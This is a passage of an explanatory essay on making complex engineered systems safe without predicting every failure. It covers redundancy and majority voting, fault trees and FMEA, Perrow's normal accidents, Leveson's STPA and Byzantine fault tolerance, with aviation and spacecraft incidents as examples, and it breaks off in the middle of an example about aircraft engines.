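# Making complex systems safe without predicting every failure: redundancy, testing and limits on behaviour

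## The argument and the terms it uses

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering that aims to prevent machines, industrial plants and computer programs from doing harm. Much of the work is predicting how a system could fail and designing against each possible failure. But complex systems can fail in more ways than anyone can list, so engineers also use methods that don't require knowing exactly what will go wrong. They add backups, build and test carefully, and limit what the system as a whole can do. The argument for these methods is that a system can be acceptably safe even if nobody has a complete list of its possible failures.

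A modern airliner has more than a million parts, with hundreds of miles of wiring between dozens of computer systems, according to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators judge the reliability of aircraft. Any part can break, and some breakages do damage only in combination with others or in unusual weather. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 began to lose power at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean, and soon all four engines had stopped. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry had thought losing all four was so unlikely that it taught pilots to read the signs as an instrument failure. The cause was volcanic ash, which nobody had considered. The aircraft glided out of the ash cloud, the engines restarted, and the crew landed in Jakarta. The extra engines did not help, because the ash stopped them all. The crew could still rely on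 the aircraft's height, its ability to glide and engines that could restart in flight, all of which were useful whatever had stopped the engines.

Aviation regulators also expect failures that nobody predicted. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that no single fault in a commercial aircraft may cause a catastrophic failure, one that prevents safe flight and landing. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised designers to assume that further failures will follow on the same flight unless the combination is extremely improbable, and warned that one protective technique is seldom adequate. Quality and backup systems come first among its recommended techniques. The encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1* lists eleven techniques, including "designed failure effect limits", which restrict the damage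 a failure can do. The current version of the FAA guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, keeps a section on the same design concept.

### Faults, failures and hazards

A fault is a defect in a part, a program or a design, and it may go unnoticed until something triggers it. A failure occurs when a part or system stops doing what it should. For example, a hairline crack in a pump shaft is a fault, and the shaft snapping is a failure. One failure may result from several faults, as Thomas (2017) notes in the lecture *Safety-Critical Systems*. Unlike hardware, software does not wear out. Its failures generally come from faults that people introduced when specifying, designing or writing the program, and each fault causes a failure whenever certain circumstances arise.

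A failure mode is one particular way in which a part or system can fail. Thomas gives the example of a valve, which may stick open or stick shut. If the valve feeds a tank, sticking open floods the tank and sticking shut cuts off its supply, so a plan for "valve failure" that doesn't distinguish the two is of little use.

A hazard is a state of the system from which harm can follow, such as an overfilled tank. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes a delivery robot that goes too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians, which is a hazard even if the robot hits nobody. The robot can get into that state through a misjudgement of road conditions, a wrong output from the pedestrian detector, a bug in the speed controller or broken brakes. Since many failure modes can lead to one hazard, a list of hazards is usually much shorter than a list of failure modes, and the argument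 relies heavily on that difference.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions among parts that each work correctly. They attribute the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl wholly or partly to such interactions.

A system is reliable if it does its task and safe if it does no harm. Thomas notes that a car that often fails to start is unreliable but may be perfectly safe. *Safety* retells an example of the opposite case from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a pressure tank of flammable gas more reliable because it is less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas above a set pressure can make the tank safer, even if its walls are thinner.

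Safety depends more on reliability in some systems than in others. A train that fails can stop on the track, which is a safe state, meaning a condition in which the system does no harm. An aircraft at 37,000 feet has no safe state within reach and must keep flying until it can land, so its safety depends directly on the reliability of its engines and controls.

### The argument, premise by premise

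With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A complex system has too many failure modes for anyone to list them all in advance.
2. Redundancy, which means having more parts than the task needs, lets a system survive the failure of a part whatever caused it, provided the other parts do not fail at the same time.
3. Testing and quality assurance (reviews, standards and inspections) reduce the number of faults, and testing gives evidence about how often the whole system fails.
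4. Bounding, which means fixing a limit on behaviour or damage, caps the harm from whatever failures get through.
5. Therefore engineers can make a complex system acceptably safe without a complete list of its failure modes.

Redundancy, testing and bounding all work largely regardless of what causes a failure. With a redundant engine, a pilot can keep flying whether the first engine stopped because of a bird, a cracked blade or a blocked fuel line. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1956 how a machine with backups could be more reliable than its parts. Bounding is similar, since a relief valve opens at its set pressure whether a fire or an operator's mistake raised the pressure. In testing, a count of failures includes the ones nobody foresaw.

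The methods also fill gaps in one another. A helicopter cannot carry a spare rotor, so engineers have to rely entirely on quality, designing and building the blades so that failure is extremely improbable. Elsewhere, designers place several protections one behind another, an approach called defence in depth.

Some industries define "acceptably safe" numerically. For a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner, the usual target is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of flight, and Thomas repeats a derivation of it. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Suppose each aircraft also has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, making 100 conditions. If none of them is to occur in the life of the fleet, their combined rate can be at most about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which allows 10⁻⁹ for each condition.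 The calculation counts conditions, such as the loss of all engine power, rather than their causes, so engine failures from ash, ice and bad fuel would all count towards the same limit.

Critics concentrate on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is fairly secure, at least as a description of practice, because no technique of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete result. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) goes further, using the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 to dispute the idea that failures are always foreseeable in principle and always imply that somebody made an error. The argument needs only the weaker claim that no design team can list every possible failure.

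The problem with premise 2 is its proviso. In the ash cloud of 1982, all four engines failed together, so having four was no safer than having one. How much safety backups add depends on how often they fail together, which is hard to measure. Backups also add more parts and more interactions between them. Downer cites several writers who think that redundancy can add complexity until the complexity becomes the main source of unreliability.

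The dispute over premise 3 is about how much evidence testing can supply. Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing insufficient on its own for anything beyond everyday risks. They write that for failure rates as low as those in aviation, engineers must also have a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are. This is a problem for the argument, because such understanding comes close to the foresight that premise 1 rules out. The two are not quite the same, since an engineer may understand a design thoroughly and still not have thought of volcanic ash.

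Premise 4 attracts less criticism, but engineers can set a limit only if they know which states are dangerous. They fit a relief valve, for example, because they have already thought of high pressure. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly note that fault-tolerant designs depend on well-defined safety requirements. The conclusion therefore needs a narrower reading than its wording suggests, because engineers may do without a complete list of failure modes but still need a good list of hazards.

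A different objection is that safety measures can themselves do harm. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), collected cases from American reactors:

- To protect pipes from earthquakes, plants had added thousands of snubbers, devices that anchor the piping to the building. These made the piping more rigid and put it under more stress in everyday running.
- At the St. Lucie plant in Florida the owner proposed to start the backup diesel generators whenever the power grid was on alert, to check that they worked. The regulator's staff decided against requiring this, because running the generators without a load might damage them.
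- Filling a reactor building with nitrogen prevents hydrogen from burning there, but workers then need breathing apparatus to go in, and they inspect less.

So backups, tests and limits may each reduce safety in some way. Nichols and Wildavsky believe that adding more and more such measures is often ineffective, but they do not weigh the harm in these cases against the benefit. The cases do show that engineers have to judge a new protection by its effect on the whole plant.

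### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this criticism part of a general theory of risk in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* contrasts two strategies. Anticipation is a central authority's attempt to predict and prevent dangers. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. For example, a ban on the sale of certain drugs is anticipation, while an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

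Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He wrote that resilience is inferior only under strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". As Short (1990) restates the rule in the review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, anticipation is preferable when people can predict a change well and know well what to do about it. If either condition is missing, Wildavsky recommended more resilience and less anticipation, since prevention may then do more harm than good and use up resources that could have gone to health and safety. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write on the economics website Econlib that resilience instead needs a large stock of general resources, such as knowledge, wealth and organisational capacity, that people can apply to problems they did not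 foresee.

Spare engines and relief valves are general resources in a similar sense. Wildavsky counted backup parts among the things that make a system safe, subject to the condition in premise 2. In a passage that Short quotes, he says redundancy works as long as a part's failure is "independent of the failure of its backups".

The theory only partly supports the engineers' argument. Wildavsky was writing about whole societies, which can lose a company or abandon a technology and learn from the experience, whereas the passengers of an airliner cannot learn from its crash. Engineers install backups and limits beforehand so that a failure does no harm. The timing makes this a form of anticipation, but it requires much less knowledge of what will happen. Bloomfield and Rushby describe resilience, in the sense of recovery after an unsafe failure, as a last resort in traditional safety engineering,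 and they do not think it directly applicable to systems whose failure would be irreversible.

Other readers also doubted the general preference for resilience. Short objected that vague future benefits from trial and error will hardly reassure people whose lives are put at risk by other people's errors. Short added that much of the improvement in public health came from deliberate monitoring for hazards, in which governments took an active, anticipatory role. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) found resilience and risk analysis comparably suitable for such threats.

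Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, proposed that anticipation is worthwhile for a familiar technology whose accidents are not catastrophic, but that a general capacity to respond may be more cost-effective for an unfamiliar technology, where anticipation is difficult or impossible. This leaves out unfamiliar technologies whose accidents are catastrophic, the hardest case because prediction is weak and recovery may come too late. Methods that contain a failure of unknown cause before it does harm would be most valuable in this case, if they work.

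Wildavsky saw a need for some prediction. In *Trial Without Error*, an April 1979 letter about the Three Mile Island accident, he called the choice between anticipation and resilience a matter of balance. He suggested that people should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they occur, since leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond.

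The engineers' argument, too, is about where to put effort. Suppose a design team has covered the failure modes that are likely or especially dangerous and has some time left. Finding one more way for a tank to reach too high a pressure would let the team guard against that cause, while designing a better relief valve would give some protection against every cause, including those missing from the team's list. Some things still require prediction. A pilot who knows about volcanic ash can stay out of it, which is better protection than any number of engines. Regulators continue to require safety assessments for reasons like this, and in August 2024 the FAA issued a rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), to standardise how manufacturers of large aircraft carry them out.

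## Why failures cannot all be listed in advance

Engineers have two standard ways of working out how a system might fail. They can take each part in turn and ask what would happen if it failed, or start from a possible accident and work back to its causes. Both methods find many dangers before anyone gets hurt, but the gaps they leave show why failures cannot all be listed in advance.

### Up from the parts, down from the accident

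In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and record how each part can fail, how often, and what the failure would do to the whole system. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Experience suggests that 90% of failures are open circuits, 5% are short circuits and 5% are spread across 28 rarer modes. An open circuit in one amplifier does no harm, because the other keeps working, but a short circuit in either one disables the system. The analysts count all 28 rarer modes as disabling instead of studying them. Short circuits and the rarer modes each contribute 0.05 × 10⁻³ per amplifier, so the chance that a single failure disables the system is 4 × 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 5,000.

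Engineers can partly work around an incomplete list by counting the rarer failure modes as disabling, because they then need to know only how common those modes are, not what each one does. This works for unusual failures of a part already in the table. But FMEA considers failures one at a time, so the table has no row for both amplifiers failing open together.

Fault tree analysis can deal with combinations. Engineers begin with an accident or system failure, called the top event, and ask what could immediately cause it. They ask the same about each of those causes, and stop when they reach events whose frequency they can estimate. Despite the name, most entries in a fault tree are failures and human errors, not hidden defects. The NASA manual describes a motor with two fuel lines, A and B. Each line has two valves one after the other, a block valve and a control valve, and either line can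 feed the motor. A small tree for the loss of fuel looks like this:

- No fuel reaches the motor, if both of these happen (an AND gate):
  - Line A is blocked, if either of these happens (an OR gate):
    - block valve A sticks shut
    - control valve A sticks shut
  - Line B is blocked, if either of these happens (an OR gate):
    - block valve B sticks shut
    - control valve B sticks shut

The smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event are called minimal cut sets. This tree has four, each made up of one valve from line A and one from line B. If each valve sticks shut on one mission in 1,000 and the valves fail independently, both valves in a given pair stick shut on one mission in a million, and the motor loses its fuel on about four missions in a million.

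The tree leaves out an empty fuel tank, which alone would stop the motor. It also leaves out dirty fuel that jams all four valves, and omitting this common-cause failure would make the calculated figure far too low. An engineer can add both, but only after thinking of them. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those the analyst judges realistic.

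NASA was slow to adopt such calculations. Early in the Apollo programme, an estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was unacceptably low. This discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, and NASA relied on FMEA and similar methods instead. The nuclear industry turned to numerical analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US nuclear regulator.

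### The number of combinations

Suppose a system has 1,000 parts and each can fail in only one way. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of failures, and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples. An engineer who spent one minute on each pair would need about four working years, and the triples would take almost 1,400. With two failure modes per part, there are four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples. Timing, weather and the state of the software multiply the cases further. Just 32 yes-or-no values in a computer's memory have more than four billion possible combinations. An airliner with a million parts has about 500 billion pairs of parts.

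There are too many combinations to check every one by hand, but it may still be possible to find the dangerous ones. Most combinations are harmless. In the fuel system, where each of the four valves can stick open or shut, there are 24 ways for two different valves to fail. Four of them cut off the fuel, two make it impossible to shut off, and the other 18 do neither. The fault tree identifies the four that cut off the fuel without anyone having to check all 24, and software can do the same for much larger systems. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a risk analysis of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences, built from hundreds of fault trees.

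A more serious limit is that engineers can combine only the failures and conditions they have already put into the model, so faster computers do not help them find the ones they left out.

### What the lists leave out

When a 747 flew into volcanic ash in 1982, it met a condition outside the aircraft that the failure analysis had left out. According to Downer, engineers thought even one engine failure highly unlikely. To use invented figures, if each engine stopped independently on one flight in 10,000, all four would stop on one flight in 10¹⁶. That calculation does not apply inside an ash cloud, which can stop all four engines at once. A more detailed study of how engines break would not have changed the estimate much, because the missing information was about the air the aircraft might fly through.

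A familiar part can also fail in an unfamiliar way. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through about 38,000 feet when its display showed that it was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the crew landed safely back in Perth.

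*In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (ATSB, 2007), the official Australian investigation, traces the 2005 event back to June 2001, when one of six accelerometers (sensors that measure acceleration) in a unit on the aircraft failed. Most failed accelerometers give a reading of zero, but this one, number 5, gave a high reading, and the unit stopped using it. Because of a hidden software error, the unit no longer recognised number 5 as faulty after the power had been turned off and on again. When number 6 failed during the 2005 flight, the software excluded it and began using the false readings from number 5.

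The manufacturers had tested the software before certification, but no test reproduced the sequence of a high-reading failure, a restart and a second large failure. The two failures alone would not have been enough, since four other units of the same type had lost two accelerometers without sending false data. An FMEA could have listed "accelerometer fails" and still missed the danger, which depended on the false reading, the restart and the order of events.

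Experience in service may not reveal such a failure mode either. An Airbus A330 pitched down west of Learmonth in 2008, and ATSB's *In-flight upset* traced the event to a failure mode known to have occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation.

Some accidents happen without any part failing. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which was expected but missing from the software requirements. The programmers had also set the software to start early, to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software had worked as specified, so a list of the ways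 each part could break would not have included this design fault.

A less serious case from the same handbook happened on Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and the cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks removed them.

### Perrow's normal accidents

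After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory that in some systems, accidents from unforeseen interactions are inevitable. *Accidents, Normal* attributes the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before, while the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Each would have been easy to handle alone, but together they gave the operators misleading indications. The operators responded as they had been trained, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

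According to the theory, a system is prone to such accidents if it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that are hard to see or understand. In a chemical plant, for example, waste heat from one stage may warm an earlier one. Tight coupling means that there is little time or slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand how it fails even if they can't prevent it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or postpone a decision. Perrow rates nuclear plants high on both.

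In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow calls some accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are common. He argues that more safety devices may not help, since ordinary precautions add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Perrow concludes that society should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, cut them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

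*Perrow's `System Accidents'* objects that complexity and tight coupling do not produce accidents by themselves. An airliner has both properties on every flight, and almost every flight ends safely. The theory also explains fewer disasters than one might expect. Perrow accepts that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. He considers ordinary component failures far more common than system accidents.

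The claim that system accidents are inevitable is also hard to use without a rate. Perrow's chart of industries has no units on either axis, so a regulator could not tell from it whether a reactor will have a system accident in ten years or in ten million. Perrow himself notes that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so.

A rival school, high reliability theory, emphasises training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level of an organisation. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared it with Perrow's theory using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and Perrow reports that high reliability theory fared worse. The comparison supports Perrow's account of how surprises arise more than his claim that accidents are inevitable, since in a near miss something prevented the accident.

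Premise 1 does not depend on the outcome of this debate, because it relies only on Perrow's more modest claim that small failures can combine in unforeseen ways.

### Many causes, few hazards

Many causes can lead to one hazard, so engineers may get further by listing hazards than by listing causes. Analysts of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, needed only three fault trees, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, these gave a complete overview of a complex weapon.

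A short list of hazards is a good answer to the counting problem if protections also work against causes that nobody foresaw, as one did in the 777 incident. The aircraft's main flight computer compared the suspect unit's acceleration values with those from a backup unit and limited the effect of extreme ones. The manufacturer had added this feature in case that unit sent abnormal data. Engineers judged it unnecessary after analysis and testing indicated that such data could not occur, but the manufacturer kept it. The ATSB found that it prevented a more severe upset.

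The aviation industry could identify the loss of all four engines as a dangerous state but disregarded it as too improbable. A short list of hazards therefore helps only if engineers keep a hazard on it even when they cannot see how it would arise. Doing so takes money and effort, and no design team can guard against every state it can imagine, so engineers still have to make some judgement about probability.

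Another weakness of hazard lists is that their entries are broad, which is partly why the lists are short. Leveson and Thomas give "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" as a single hazard, but it becomes ten when they break it down into problems of braking, acceleration and steering. A list can also omit a hazard altogether, most easily one outside what the designers regard as their system. For example, the makers of the anti-theft device presumably considered thieves and car parks but did not think about ferries.

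### Leveson's method

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from unacceptable outcomes instead of broken parts. She and her co-author John Thomas illustrate it with the brakes of an aircraft.

The engineers first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths and injuries. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, usually no more than seven to ten, without mentioning any part of the system. One hazard is an aircraft coming too close to something on the ground. Brake failure is left off the list because it is only one possible cause of that hazard. Next they turn each hazard into a constraint, a condition that the system must always meet. For example, the aircraft must slow down at a certain rate within a certain time of landing.

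The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The pilots set an automatic brake controller, for instance, and the controller operates the wheel brakes and receives the wheel speeds. For each command, the engineers look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. STPA divides these into four types:

| Type of unsafe command | Example for the automatic brakes |
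|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No braking after landing, although the pilots have switched the system on |
| Given when harmful | Braking during a normal take-off |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Braking begins too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Finally, the engineers work out why each unsafe command might occur. While the anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero. A controller that treats a reading of zero as "stopped" will then fail to brake a moving aircraft, even though neither the sensor nor the computer has broken. The engineers can now require that the controller not rely on wheel speed alone.

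The entry for missing commands matters because a safety device can itself block an action that people need. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so the designers of one airliner programmed its software to block them until it detected a landing, partly from the spin of the wheels. When one of these aircraft landed on a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning normally, the reversers stayed blocked, and the aircraft ran off the end. The designers had prevented reverse thrust in the air without ensuring that pilots could use it on the ground.

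Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that highly reliable components do nothing to prevent an accident in which components interact unsafely without failing. A second computer running the Mars Polar Lander's software would have stopped the engines at the same height. Instead of aiming to prevent failures, she would enforce constraints on the system's behaviour, for example with a monitor or an interlock. Her disagreement with premise 2 is limited, because she accepts that reliability engineering can improve safety in fairly simple electromechanical systems, where most accidents do come from failed components. The STPA handbook also includes redundancy among the ways of controlling such failures.

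The evidence for STPA is encouraging but comes mostly from its developers. Leveson reports that an analysis of a new American missile defence system found so many ways for it to launch a missile inadvertently that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these cases, every component was working as intended. Leveson and Thomas add that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at lower cost. If so, engineers who use only the older methods are missing dangers they could find in advance. But no one can infer from the number of dangers found how many remain.

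Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command provably complete, but engineers still have to think of the circumstances that fall under each type. Their handbook gives an open-ended list of reasons why a brake controller might not register a landing, including a wet runway, a crosswind and a failed sensor.

### How much an incomplete list is worth

Leveson (2020) writes in *Safety III* that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that people can foresee and prevent everything. In practice, engineers have to decide how far to trust an analysis they know is incomplete.

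The effect of overlooking a cause of failure depends on how low a failure rate the analysis has to support. A fault tree adds up the probabilities of the causes it contains, so every omission makes the total too low. Suppose a tree gives a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour but omits a cause that occurs once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷). The true rate is then about 100 times the calculated one. If the calculated rate had been one in 1,000 per hour, the same omission would have made almost no difference. Analysis in advance can therefore support a modest safety claim fairly well, but it is weak evidence on its own for the extremely low rates required in aviation.

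An incomplete list of possible failures can still help engineers decide what to fix first. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a fault tree contribute significantly to the probability of the top event. Engineers can remove much of the known risk by dealing with those events first, but the analysis covers only the events included in the tree.

Engineers cannot list every failure in advance, which gives them a reason to want protections that do not depend on a complete list, but it is not evidence that any particular protection works.

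## Redundancy: what backups and voting achieve

Redundancy is the best-known protection that works without a complete list of failures, and Downer considers it engineers' most important tool for making complex, safety-critical technologies reliable. When parts fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities, as with the fuel valves, to get figures far too low to confirm by laboratory testing.

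Backups often fail together, as the engines did in the ash cloud. Even when every part fails independently, redundancy has limits and drawbacks.

### Spares and parallel parts

A standby part, such as an emergency generator, sits idle until another part fails. Parallel parts, such as the engines of an airliner, all run at once, and each can carry more than its normal share if another stops.

A standby part needs something to detect the failure and switch it on. It can also fail while idle, without anyone noticing. According to Downer, the FAA criticised the rudder control of the Boeing 737 on these grounds in May 1995. The mechanism relied mainly on one slide and kept a second in reserve, so the second could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods.

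Regular tests shorten the time a backup can be broken without anyone noticing. If a spare generator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any week and is tested weekly, the chance that it has already failed when the power goes out is about 1 in 2,000. With yearly tests, it is about 1 in 40.

Failures show up sooner in parallel parts, but somebody still has to act on them. Koopman argues in *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) that the crew of a twin-engined aircraft must learn of the first engine failure at once, so that they can land before the second engine fails.

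Two engines add their thrust, but two computers that calculate the same number are harder to combine. If they disagree, neither result shows which computer is wrong. With a third computer, a voter can take the majority result.

### Two out of three

Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, which often failed. In January 1952 von Neumann gave a series of lectures on the problem, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He proposed feeding the same data into three identical machines and accepting the result that at least two of them gave.

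Let p be the probability that one machine gives a wrong answer, and suppose for now that the voter is perfect. The system is wrong if two or three machines are wrong:

- Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three possible pairs and the remaining machine must be right.
- All three are wrong with probability p³.

The sum is 3p² − 3p³ + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. If p is 0.01, this comes to 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, so the trio is wrong about 34 times less often than one machine. The benefit shrinks as the machines get worse:

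| One machine wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000298 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |

If each machine has more than a 0.5 chance of being wrong, voting makes matters worse, because the majority is then more likely to be wrong than any single machine. Any part reaches that point if it runs for long enough. Suppose a part fails at a constant rate and lasts 1,000 hours on average. On a ten-hour mission it has about a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and a voting trio has about a 3 in 10,000 chance. But if nobody repairs the trio, its first part fails after 333 hours on average and its second 500 hours later, so the trio loses its majority after an average of 833 hours, sooner than a single part would fail. Voting therefore suits short missions, or systems where someone promptly replaces failed parts.

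Von Neumann also allowed for voters that make mistakes. If a voter gives the wrong output with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result rises to ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). In a long calculation, the output of one stage is the input of the next, so the designer has to triplicate and vote at every stage. Von Neumann showed that if ε is 1/6 or more, the errors build up until the final answer is no better than a coin toss. Below 1/6, the error rate can settle slightly above ε, but it can't fall below ε because the machine can't be more reliable than the last part in the chain. With voters that are wrong 8% of the time, for example, about 10% of results are wrong however often the designer repeats the voting.

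To get past this limit, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of thousands. A signal on at least 93% of the wires meant "yes", a signal on at most 7% meant "no", and anything in between counted as a malfunction. The final answer no longer depended on one part, so the machine could be as reliable as its designer wanted, as long as each part failed in less than about 1.07% of its operations.

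Von Neumann's method for building reliable computers from unreliable parts needed an enormous amount of hardware. He considered a computer with 2,500 tubes, each failing once in 200 operations, and asked for an average of eight hours between errors. The designer would have to multiply the whole machine 14,000 times. A further 25% increase in size would make it 1,600 times more reliable, but von Neumann still called the method impractical for the technology of the time. Gács (1986) likewise held that reliable computing with unreliable components must use massive parallelism. Three or four copies are enough in practice only because engineers start with parts that are already good, so redundancy builds on careful manufacture and cannot replace it.

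### Parts that give conflicting answers

Majority voting on a calculation works only if all the working computers start from the same data. If several computers rely on one sensor, and it fails by sending a different reading to each of them, every computer may calculate correctly and still get a different answer.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this kind of failure through a story about treacherous generals. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants, and some of these officers may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. In a computer system, a traitor is any part that has failed. The commander might be a sensor, and the lieutenants the computers that use its reading.

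With three officers, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Call the lieutenants A and B, and suppose the commander tells A to attack while B tells A that the order was to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and B is lying. A must then attack, because a loyal commander ordered it.
- The commander is a traitor who told A to attack and B to retreat, and B is reporting truthfully.

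A cannot tell the two cases apart because it receives the same messages in both, so it has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, B has to retreat whenever the commander orders it to, whatever A reports. So in the second case, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a method let nine officers cope with three traitors. Three officers could then use it by each playing three of the nine parts. One traitor among them would control only three parts, so the method would let three officers cope with one traitor, which the result rules out. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to survive f failures.

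Four officers, a commander and three lieutenants, can cope with one traitor. The commander sends each lieutenant an order, each lieutenant tells the other two what the order was, and each then follows the majority of the three versions he has received. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has at least two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and pass on exactly what they heard, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

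Engineers call this ability Byzantine fault tolerance. It is the clearest example of making a system safe without listing its possible failures, because the designer assumes only how many parts will fail, not how. Lamport and colleagues write that the traitors "may do anything they wish". The proof covers a part that goes silent, sends random numbers or sends exactly the values that do the most harm.

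The method also assumes that messages between working parts arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that the receiver can detect when one is missing. Larger groups need many more messages to agree on one value. Four members need nine, and the seven members required to survive two failures need 156. If members can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, a traitor cannot misreport an order without being caught, and a solution exists for any number of members and traitors.

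The guarantee also holds only for up to f failures. A fourth computer protects the system against a worse kind of failure, but it is also another part that can fail. If each of four computers fails with probability 0.01, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.0006, twice the figure for three computers with a simple majority vote.

### The voter and the switch

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone can make the whole system unsafe. Backups are supposed to remove such points, but the designer may overlook something that the backups share. Koopman gives the example of two aircraft engines fed by one fuel pump. He also cites a Siemens study of electronic throttles for cars, which found two redundant throttle signals that both passed through a single converter.

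The voter or switch is harder to get rid of, because redundancy itself requires it. Suppose three computers each fail with probability 0.01 and the voter fails with probability 0.001. The system's probability of failure is then about 0.0013, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the voter, so making the computers more reliable would hardly help.

Adding backup voters only moves the problem, since something must then choose between the voters. Some of these mechanisms are "single points of failure: they just have to work correctly", in the words of a 1993 report to the FAA that Downer quotes. Engineers sensibly try to make them much simpler than the parts they manage, but Downer notes that the mechanisms tend to become complex too, because it can be hard to work out which of several parts is wrong.

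An aircraft manufacturer can leave some of the decisions about which component to rely on to the pilot. Downer believes this can make an aircraft easier to certify without making it safer, because regulators assess the crew separately from the machine. In January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 had trouble in one engine. The pilot shut down the other, which could have kept the aircraft flying, and it crashed near Kegworth in England.

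### When four engines are worse than two

A backup helps if a failed part just stops working, but some parts damage their surroundings when they fail. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on one engine, and the engines fail independently.

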